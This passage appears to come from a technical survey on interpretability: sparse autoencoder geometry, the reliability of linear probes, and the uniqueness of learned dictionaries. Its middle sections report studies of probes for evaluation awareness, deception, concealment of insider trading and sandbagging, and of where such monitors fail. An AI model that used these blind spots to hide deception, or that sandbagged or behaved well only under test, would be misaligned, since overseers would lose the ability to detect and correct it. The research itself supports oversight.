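Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on artificial data with known shapes. They made six versions of each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each artificial activation had 128 dimensions and was the sum of points on four of the 48 shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to fire at once, and measured how well a small group of latents could rebuild each shape's contribution.

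The score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE spread each shape across unrelated groups, and with more, it used redundant latents. Even at its best score, the SAE can't have fully captured the shapes, because four of them together span about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents can't specify a position on all of them. The benchmark shows how the regimes change with sparsity, but not that an ordinary SAE can reach the ideal one.

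In Llama 3.1 8B, five SAE designs all gave diluted representations, meaning that reconstructing a shape took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

### Grouping latents that fire together

If one shape is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, but latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It records only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$), and fits the probability of each pattern:

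$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i g_i s_i\Big)$$

$g_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. After allowing for all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on. Captured shapes give positive couplings, shattered ones give negative couplings, and diluted ones give a mixture, so the method searches for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign.

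In the artificial data, this method recovered the shapes even from SAEs that hadn't captured them. In Llama, the researchers tried grouping nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity didn't. When applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new group that seems to track measurement error in scientific text.

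Nine latents chosen in advance make an easy test, and firing patterns can mislead. Latents for "starts with L" and "starts with S" never fire on the same word, so they could have a strong negative coupling without being neighbouring patches of the same object. Concepts that often occur together cause the opposite problem. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried two other grouping methods based on firing statistics, on artificial data with 128 known shapes. The groups explained 60% and 65% of the variance in each shape's contribution when the shapes occurred independently, but only 41% and 59% when the shapes were correlated. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping after training as a workaround.

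### Which failures does this explain?

Manifolds account well for latents that divide a continuous concept but have no clear meaning individually, like the many latents that Makelov and colleagues found for simple attributes of a sentence. Manifolds also explain why steering with one latent often works badly. Pushing an activation far along the direction for one patch of the manifold takes it off the manifold.

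Larger geometric objects explain less of the disagreement between runs. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched poorly, but their latents gave very similar layouts of the points on a given shape. They conclude that SAEs capture the same geometry and differ only in how they divide it. But they also point out that any SAE with good reconstruction must preserve the geometry, so the similar layouts were almost guaranteed and would appear even if the model didn't use the shape.

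The unmatched latents from the seed experiments don't look much like patches of a curve either. Many responded to particular spellings, and most of Paulo and Belrose's pairs were either close matches or not matches at all. If different seeds had tiled the same circle at different rotations, the similarities would be mostly high. A region with hundreds of dimensions, like the one Gerasimov and colleagues proposed, fits these results better than a simple curve.

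First letters are harder for the theory to explain. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with a few straight, perpendicular features, so it doesn't need a curved shape. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also explain splitting without a curved shape. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, and point out that a standard latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If no single boundary separates a concept from everything else, several latents together may do so, each ruling out different inputs. Even several latents can fail to separate a narrow concept whose examples lie among other members of a broader category.

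Representations of discrete values can still form a shape. Wurgaft and colleagues found that when Llama had to count forward from one letter to another, its representations of the letters lay in alphabetical order along an open curve. That curve would help explain how the model finds the letter four places after M, but not why a latent for words starting with "S" fails to activate on "short".

### Is the choice of shape unique?

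If manifolds are the right units, a better tool should find each one whole. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced *block-sparse featurizers*, which replace single latents with blocks of directions that switch on together and allow negative strengths. On artificial shapes, the matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The image classifier InceptionV1 has neurons that each detect curves at certain angles, and one block covered every angle.

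The directions inside a block are arbitrary. If $D$ contains the block's directions, $z$ their strengths and $Q$ any rotation, then

$$zD = (zQ^\top)(QD)$$

so the rotated directions describe every activation equally well. Only the subspace they span could be unique.

In practice, even the subspaces varied between runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-sparse featurizers that differed only in their seeds. Some shapes were divided between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Which shapes were divided changed from run to run. This looks like a failure of training rather than a real ambiguity, because every shape was captured by a single block in at least one run. Making overlapping blocks compete also raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

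Other ambiguities would remain even with perfect training. Infinitely many curves pass through the seven weekday points, so the arcs between them on a fitted circle depend on the fitting method. It can also be unclear whether activations form one shape or several. Adding a point on one circle to a point on another circle in a perpendicular plane gives a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If the two circles are always active together, the same activations fit either two circles or one torus.

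To decide such cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Two circles with independent positions are therefore two features, while a single circle is irreducible, because one coordinate almost determines the other. Breeds of dog are reducible if each has its own direction. But independence depends on the data as well as the network. If the positions on the two circles became correlated in a new collection of text, the torus they form could count as a single feature under this rule, even though the network had not changed.

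## What does a probe read when it scores well?

A researcher using a probe doesn't have to choose a dictionary or a shape, because the labels already define the concept. But the probe can take a shortcut by reading something that correlates with the label, such as writing style, topic or format.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Most probes are logistic regressions. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and a score $s = w\cdot h + b$, training lowers the average of

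$$\log\left(1+e^{-ys}\right)$$

This loss falls whenever positive examples score higher and negative ones lower, whether the scores depend on the concept or on some other property of the activations. If training starts from $w = 0$ with equal numbers of each class, the first step moves $w$ along $\delta$, the difference between the class averages. Every cue that differs between the classes therefore gets some weight from the start.

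Suppose that an activation has two numbers with independent noise of variance 1. The first reflects the concept and is 1 higher on average for positive examples. The second reflects writing style and is 2 higher, because the positive examples happen to come from a more formal source. The best linear probe weights each cue by how far it separates the classes, so its direction is (1, 2). When the noise is normally distributed, a probe's AUROC is

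$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt2\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this probe with one that reads only the concept.

| Style in the test data | $\delta$ | Probe along (1, 2) | Concept-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated to the label | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Reversed | (1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.76 |

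The probe that relies on style does much better on data like the training data, so a researcher who picks the probe with the highest validation score will pick it. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of (1, 2) more precise. A difference in means doesn't help either, because here it gives the same direction.

A probe may use style even when the concept separates the classes perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this happens if style also separates the examples closest to the boundary. With separable data, long training moves a logistic regression towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest example. Suppose the concept feature is ±1 on hard examples and ±3 on easy ones, while the style feature is ±1 and agrees with the label only on the hard ones. Using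 the concept alone gives a margin of 1, and weighting both features equally gives 1.41. Training therefore moves towards equal weights, even if most examples are easy and style usually contradicts the label. A hard example with the opposite style would then score 0.

### Control tasks

An early safeguard checks how much a probe could learn by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

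A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but its selectivity was only 4.5, so memorisation could explain much more of its success. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

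Control tasks of this kind don't detect a shortcut that is already in the activations. The probe along (1, 2) has only two weights and can memorise almost nothing, so it would look highly selective even though it relies mostly on style.

A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can design a control for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as predictive as before. All 50 main probes score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. This is good evidence that the probes use more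 than position, but it doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

### Tests and their format

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which could let it behave well only when tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The researchers concluded that the probe wasn't simply exploiting spurious correlations. But they compared it with only those two cues, and tests often differ from ordinary requests in other ways, such as a multiple-choice layout.

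*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effects of prompt format and purpose on probes of Llama 3.1 8B. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova added casual lines from a dialogue test and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as a test.

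| Training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was responding to the format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone had almost no effect on it, so layout seems to matter more than formality.

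Training on all four groups removed this shortcut, but the new probe may still not detect evaluation awareness. The held-out examples came from the same four sources as the training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. It also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of safety tests, as real use. Those prompts look like user requests, so the model may not have recognised them as tests either. Trying the probe on disguised tests from a fifth source, with independent evidence that the model recognises them as tests, would help to settle whether it detects evaluation awareness. Devbunova didn't test Nguyen and colleagues' probe, which used a larger model and different training data.

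### When two labels always agree

Sometimes the training data can't distinguish two concepts at all. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. For allies, the true bit and the correct move in the game are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be reading either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. For rivals the two labels are opposites, so the same probe's two AUROCs must add up to 1:

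$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct move}} = 1$$

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally prompts then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. This low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because probes trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

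Validation on ally prompts can't reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two truth probes both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival prompts were 0.080 and 0.986. The probes differed only in the system instructions used in their training prompts. Truth probes that fail on negated statements have a similar problem, because in affirmative statements truth coincides with whether the words match.

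The game is simpler than real deception. The prompt contains the bit, so the successful probes may have read a copy of that bit rather than anything like a belief. Still, the results show that an AUROC below 0.5 isn't enough to conclude that a model has lost or hidden information.

### Which deception?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) studies a common way to train deception probes. Gemma 2 9B processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell the two runs apart. It isn't given the last five tokens, so it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

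Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layers and the tokens they averaged. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements.

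The facts would also matter little if the probe used a shortcut, such as reading only the tone of the instructions. Each fact appears in both classes, so changing the facts doesn't change what separates the classes. Changing the instructions does change it, and also changes their tone and the character the model is playing.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probes on ten deception datasets:

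| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last row comes from probes trained for particular types of deception, such as concealment or white lies. It overstates what a monitor could achieve, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset on the same examples they used to score it. The highest of 16 noisy scores tends to look good even if no probe suits the dataset. Some of the gain seems real, because the best probe on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data where the type of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types, but it was among the top three for only eight.

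The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may react to honesty that doesn't fit the role. The standard probe also flagged harmless fiction.

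Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report larger reversals in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained several kinds of probe on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on cases where Mistral Small 3.1 24B falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. At the deeper of two layers, the AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. The researchers infer that the model represents these denials as the inverse of ordinary fabrications, but a reversed shortcut would produce the same scores. For example, if the lies in training were more forthcoming than the honest answers, a probe that read this difference would rank flat denials as honest.

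### A few components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a failed deception probe had missed the useful information or weighted it badly. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading, 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test), and 0.874 on a third, easier test.

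Other probes were then trained on labels from the two hard tests, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Their AUROCs were no higher than 0.950 but still far above the original role-play probe's. The components therefore contained the missing information, but the role-play probe had combined them badly.

A search for a better subset then added, at each step, the component that most improved a role-play probe's AUROC on the new test. With 13 to 15 components, the AUROC reached 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

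These scores are an upper bound because the search used labelled examples of the kind of deception the probe was supposed to detect without having seen it. Yoo and Skapars scored each probe on examples left out of the search, but these came from the same dataset. Each search also compared more than a thousand subsets. No such labels exist for an unknown kind of deception, and anyone who has them can train on them directly. The experiment shows that a good subset exists, but not how to find it beforehand.

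Two simpler ways of choosing components failed. Choosing those with the most weight in the role-play probe gave no improvement, and choosing those with the most weight in a probe trained on the new test gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. The second result can occur when a cue reverses, as in the style example. Style still separates the new examples best, so the second method would select it, but a probe trained on the old data would give it the wrong sign.

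Interpreting the components worked better. A language model read the role-play examples at each end of a component, described the contrast and rated how well it would apply in other settings. A probe using the 19 top-rated components had an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. It used no data from those tests. Its gains were 78% of the search's improvement on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

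### Three causes of failure

A probe may fail on new data because it learned a shortcut, because its label covers several concepts, or because the data have shifted. We can compare these causes with two-number activations. For the shortcut, style reverses as before. For several concepts, fabrication raises the first number by 2 and concealment raises the second by 2, and the original probe has seen only fabrication. For the shift, the concept still separates the classes by 1, but the noise has doubled. These are the AUROCs on the new data:

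| Cause | Original probe | Probe trained on old and new data | Probe trained on new data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Several concepts | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Shift in the data | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If retraining on the new data doesn't help, the original direction was probably fine. It is harder to tell a shortcut from a label that covers several concepts, because retraining helps in both cases. With the shortcut, the retrained probe scores 0.94 because it learns the new, reversed style.

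This makes the deception results ambiguous. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on each dataset's own examples, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each dataset might contain a different kind of deception, or just a different shortcut. There is some evidence of shared structure, because the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and some other kinds of deception were strongly correlated, though the counterfeiting probe's scores correlated less with the others. Yoo and Skapars' search also suggests that role-play deception shares something with the other kinds, although it selected a different subset of components for each test.

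Editing the examples is a more direct check. If changing the style of an honest answer raises its deception score, the probe is using style. If the score stays the same but the probe still misses concealment, the label may need to be divided.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept similar AUROCs on later versions of a model, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another, so users would have to recalibrate it. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. They seem to use harmful-sounding wording as a shortcut, and raising the threshold to reduce these false positives could make them miss harmful requests.

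Long prompts cause another kind of shift. If ten tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in a prompt of 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe design that handles long prompts better than averaging does. Google DeepMind drew on the findings for the probes it uses to detect attempts to misuse its models for cyberattacks.

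### Choosing better training data

Varied training data help only if they break the link between the shortcut and the label. Devbunova's four groups broke it for format, and Jayabahu's rival prompts broke it for the correct move in the game. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used a similar approach for sycophancy. In its data, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that reads only agreement would misclassify these.

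A few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to stop a probe from relying on style. In the two-number example, if style is reversed in a tenth of the training data, a probe fitted by least squares still gives style more weight than the concept, and its AUROC on data with reversed style is only 0.27. With a quarter reversed, the AUROC is 0.47. The weight on style falls to zero only when half the examples are reversed.

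Adding more kinds of deception doesn't necessarily provide this balance. When Moustafa and colleagues combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, the mixture was not the best training set for any test. All three came from one collection, so any cue specific to that collection would have remained. Similar problems occur outside deception. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency performed 37.9% worse on new collections of text, apparently because they had relied on topic and language.

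Probes can transfer broadly, however. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on false statements about the context and tested them on models' false statements about themselves. Across eight models trained to misbehave, one of the probes had a median AUROC of 0.908. A score based on the models' own reports did about equally well, at 0.913. The one clear failure was on a model that deliberately did badly at maths, where the AUROC was 0.63. Such sandbagging was also the hardest test for Yoo and Skapars, so success on other lies is weak evidence that a probe will detect it.

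### Measuring concept alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe could detect a concept after training on no examples of it. They first trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" on an image classifier. They then collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. Across 148 concepts, the second probes identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62.

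This is good evidence that accuracy can't show what a probe has learned from its training examples. It is weaker evidence that ordinary probes rely heavily on shortcuts, because the false positives were images that scored highly on the first probe. If the first probe read only the concept, with some noise, its false positives would be images where the noise made the reading too high, so the second probe would learn the same direction without using any shortcut.

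The researchers propose measuring *concept alignment*, or how well a probe captures the intended concept. Their measures include accuracy on hard examples, robustness when the images are altered, and whether the probe's score comes from the part of the image that contains the concept. This last test can expose a horse probe that relies on grass. Deception is harder to test this way, because a lie may depend on the information the model has rather than on any particular words in its answer.

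### What causal tests add

Editing inputs helps show what a probe reads. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can edit its activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B when the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice of "True" or "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top latents were the same in both rankings.

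Deleting latents that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer changed up to 27% of answers. Deleting latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random latents changed 1%. Part of the gap between 27% and 6% is expected, because the researchers selected the first group partly for its influence. The 6% result is more informative because it suggests that much of what the probe reads has little effect on this answer, though more than random latents have.

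A probe can be useful even if the concept it detects doesn't affect the next token. For example, a model may recognise that a report quotes toxic language and continue the report politely, but a probe used to monitor toxic content should still detect the quote. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found that deleting the internal features behind a toxicity probe's score in Gemma 2 2B lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. Deleting the features specific to the next token changed that token every time but barely affected the toxicity score.

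Deleting a probe's direction can also leave the model unaffected because the model has another copy of the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example $h = (y, y)$, where both numbers hold the label. If the probe reads the first number and the model uses the second, deleting the first disables the probe but doesn't affect the model. A new probe trained after the deletion would find the second copy. In a small model trained to track nested brackets, a retrained probe was still 100% accurate after such a deletion. Jiang therefore recommends retraining the probe before drawing conclusions from any deletion. When Jiang instead removed probe directions until little linear information remained, two larger models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

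Successful steering doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Moving an activation along (1, 2) changes both the concept and the style, so either could cause the change in behaviour. The direction that detects a behaviour best may also steer it poorly. For deception and high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detection and a difference in means was better for steering. They found the reverse for sycophancy.

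Nguyen and colleagues' probe detects evaluation awareness well but gives little control over the model's behaviour. When they told a model to hide its knowledge on a test, steering it with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding text to the prompt to make the model think it was in real use recovered 83%.

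## Does a true feature basis exist?

No theorem shows that a language model has one correct list of features. Some theorems show that only one dictionary fits the activations if they are sparse sums of fixed directions and the data contain enough different combinations of those directions. It is unclear whether language models meet these conditions, and current SAEs clearly don't meet some of them.

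### Rotating a network

Rotating the toy layer's activations and then undoing the rotation left its outputs unchanged, and this works for more than rotations. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W M^{-1})(M h) = W h$$

so we can replace $h$ with $Mh$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, and every output stays the same. If $M$ is a rotation, all lengths and cosine similarities stay the same too. But $M$ can also stretch. "Blue" and the diagonal "blue square" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and if $M$ triples the second number, this falls to 0.32.

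*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) applied such changes to trained image classifiers. In a handwritten-digit classifier, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each activation also lost between one and two of its ten nearest neighbours.

Fewer changes of basis leave a transformer's output unchanged. Every layer reads from and adds to the same activation, the *residual stream*, so rotating it requires adjusting the weights of every layer. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step divides it by its size. A rotation doesn't change that size, so the weights can compensate for it, provided the next weights absorb any learned scale for each number. Stretching one direction changes the size by an amount that depends on the input, so no fixed change to the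 weights can compensate. Some models also subtract the average of all the numbers, in which case the rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

The neurons inside a layer allow even fewer changes of basis, because a function such as ReLU acts on each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). We can reorder or rescale ReLU neurons without changing what the network computes, but we can't mix them. Attention heads compare vectors through dot products, so rotating both vectors in the same way doesn't change the result. But many models encode word positions by rotating pairs of numbers, so fewer rotations leave the result unchanged.

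The freedom to rotate the residual stream doesn't by itself make features ambiguous. If $h = Dz$, then $Mh = (MD)z$, so the rotated network has a different dictionary but the same features at the same strengths. Because of this freedom, however, identifying the right directions requires a criterion other than the residual stream's individual coordinates, and SAEs use sparsity.

Stretching matters more, because an SAE's loss depends on lengths. A latent for a feature of strength 1 stops firing once the penalty $\lambda$ reaches 2. If we halve that coordinate and double the weights that multiply it, the latent stops firing at $\lambda = 1$, even though the network's outputs don't change. Normalisation prevents this rescaling in the residual stream, where researchers train many SAEs.

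### One dictionary, two codes

Sparsity has to determine both the dictionary and the list of strengths, or *code*, for each activation. Hillar and Sommer (2011) distinguish these problems in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, finds the code for a known dictionary, while dictionary learning has to find both.

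A code is *$m$-sparse* if at most $m$ of its strengths differ from zero. Whether such codes are unique depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent:

$$\text{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert z\rVert_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\}$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero strengths. All $m$-sparse codes are unique exactly when the spark is greater than $2m$. If two different $m$-sparse codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2m$ vectors, with nonzero weights, that equals zero. A spark greater than $2m$ rules this out.

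Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0) for "blue", (0, 1) for "square" and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ for "blue square". Any two of these vectors are linearly independent but all three together are not, so the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, is 3. Codes that use one vector are unique because the spark is above 2, but codes with up to two vectors would need a spark above 4 to be unique. For example, the activation (1, 1) can be written as "blue square" at 1.41, or as "blue" at 1 plus "square" at 1.

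Choosing the code with fewer vectors settles that case, but not every case. The activation (2, 1) can be written as "blue" at 2 plus "square" at 1, or as "blue" at 1 plus "blue square" at 1.41. Both codes use two vectors and have no error, so a TopK SAE with two active latents could use either equally well. A penalty on total strength favours the second code, which totals 2.41 rather than 3, but that penalty is part of the SAE's training objective, not a property of the network.

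In $n$ dimensions any $n+1$ vectors are dependent, so the spark can't exceed $n+1$. Random vectors almost always reach this maximum, which makes codes with up to $n/2$ active vectors unique. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, that limit is 384. But an SAE's dictionary isn't random, and if one latent is an exact sum of two others, the spark drops to 3. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that checking the spark condition is NP-hard, so an exact check of a large dictionary is generally infeasible.

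*Coherence* is easier to calculate. It is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two vectors in the dictionary:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i\neq j}|d_i\cdot d_j|, \qquad \mu(D)\,(2m-1) < 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{spark}(D) > 2m$$

This test is very conservative. If 16,384 directions share 768 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.035 in magnitude, however we arrange them. The test can then guarantee unique codes for at most 14 active latents, while the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues used 64. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active latent.

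### When the data determine the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer prove that the same spark condition is enough to identify an unknown dictionary if the data are varied enough. Suppose activations are $m$-sparse sums of $N$ true directions with a spark above $2m$, and the data include enough examples of every combination of $m$ directions. Then any dictionary of $N$ vectors that rebuilds every activation from an $m$-sparse code must consist of the true directions, up to order and scale, regardless of how the dictionary was produced.

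The case $m = 2$ shows why. Suppose each drawing has two of the properties blue, square and large, which are stored on three perpendicular directions. Small blue squares then lie in one plane and large blue circles in another. A dictionary that uses two vectors per drawing needs two vectors in each plane. The planes meet only along the blue direction, so if the dictionary has just three vectors, one of them must lie along that direction.

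If blue drawings were always square, only one plane would contain the blue direction, and the argument would fail. Garfinkle and Hillar generalise this requirement so that each direction must be the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. Hierarchical features don't meet this requirement. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", every combination that contains "labrador" also contains "dog". These theorems therefore don't cover the data that most clearly produce absorption.

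Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows for noise and for a dictionary of the wrong size. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. Suppose 100 features form a 10-by-10 grid and each activation combines the ten features in one row or column. If a dictionary of 130 vectors fits enough of these activations using ten vectors at a time, it must contain at least 70 of the true directions, to within that error. With 200 or more vectors, the theorem guarantees nothing. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is unclear whether a given dictionary is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

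The proofs also assume enormous amounts of data. One of Hillar and Sommer's results uses $m+1$ random examples of each combination of $m$ active directions, or about 450 million examples for 100 directions with five active. For 16,384 directions with 64 active, there are more than $10^{180}$ combinations. These amounts are sufficient rather than necessary, and SAEs can succeed with far less on synthetic data, but the theorems give no guarantee for an SAE trained on a few billion words.

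### Do trained SAEs meet the conditions?

Theorems about SAEs also make strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution if two features are almost never active at once, the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. Three colours at 120 degrees to each other meet the last condition. But at most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can meet it, which would limit a layer of GPT-2 Small to 1,536 features. SAEs trained on language models also typically use dozens of latents at once.

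Wang and colleagues, in their paper on ordered SAEs, cite a proof by Song and colleagues that a TopK SAE with $k$ active latents has a spark above $2k$, and therefore unique features, if it reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Trained SAEs are far from perfect reconstruction. The standard design that Bussmann and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B left 28% of the variance unexplained.

The encoder also causes problems. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that an SAE's encoder is too simple to find the best codes. The three-vector dictionary is an example, if each activation is one of its vectors at any strength. The "blue square" latent has to stay off for "blue" and for "square", however strong they are. Its encoder weights on both numbers must therefore be zero or negative, so it can't fire on (1, 1) either. A unique code exists, but no ReLU encoder can compute it. A TopK encoder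 solves this example by keeping only the most active latents, but it still fails in harder ones.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that codes may not be unique even if the dictionary is the same in every run, because different encoders can fire different latents and reconstruct the activations equally well. They also prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both have low error, their latents occur in varied enough combinations, and the latents that fire on any two inputs are, taken together, close to perpendicular.

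They then tested several designs on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions and on activations from Pythia 160M. The table compares separate training runs. "Overlap" is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Synthetic: direction similarity | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: direction similarity | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
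| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Also penalises overlapping latents | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
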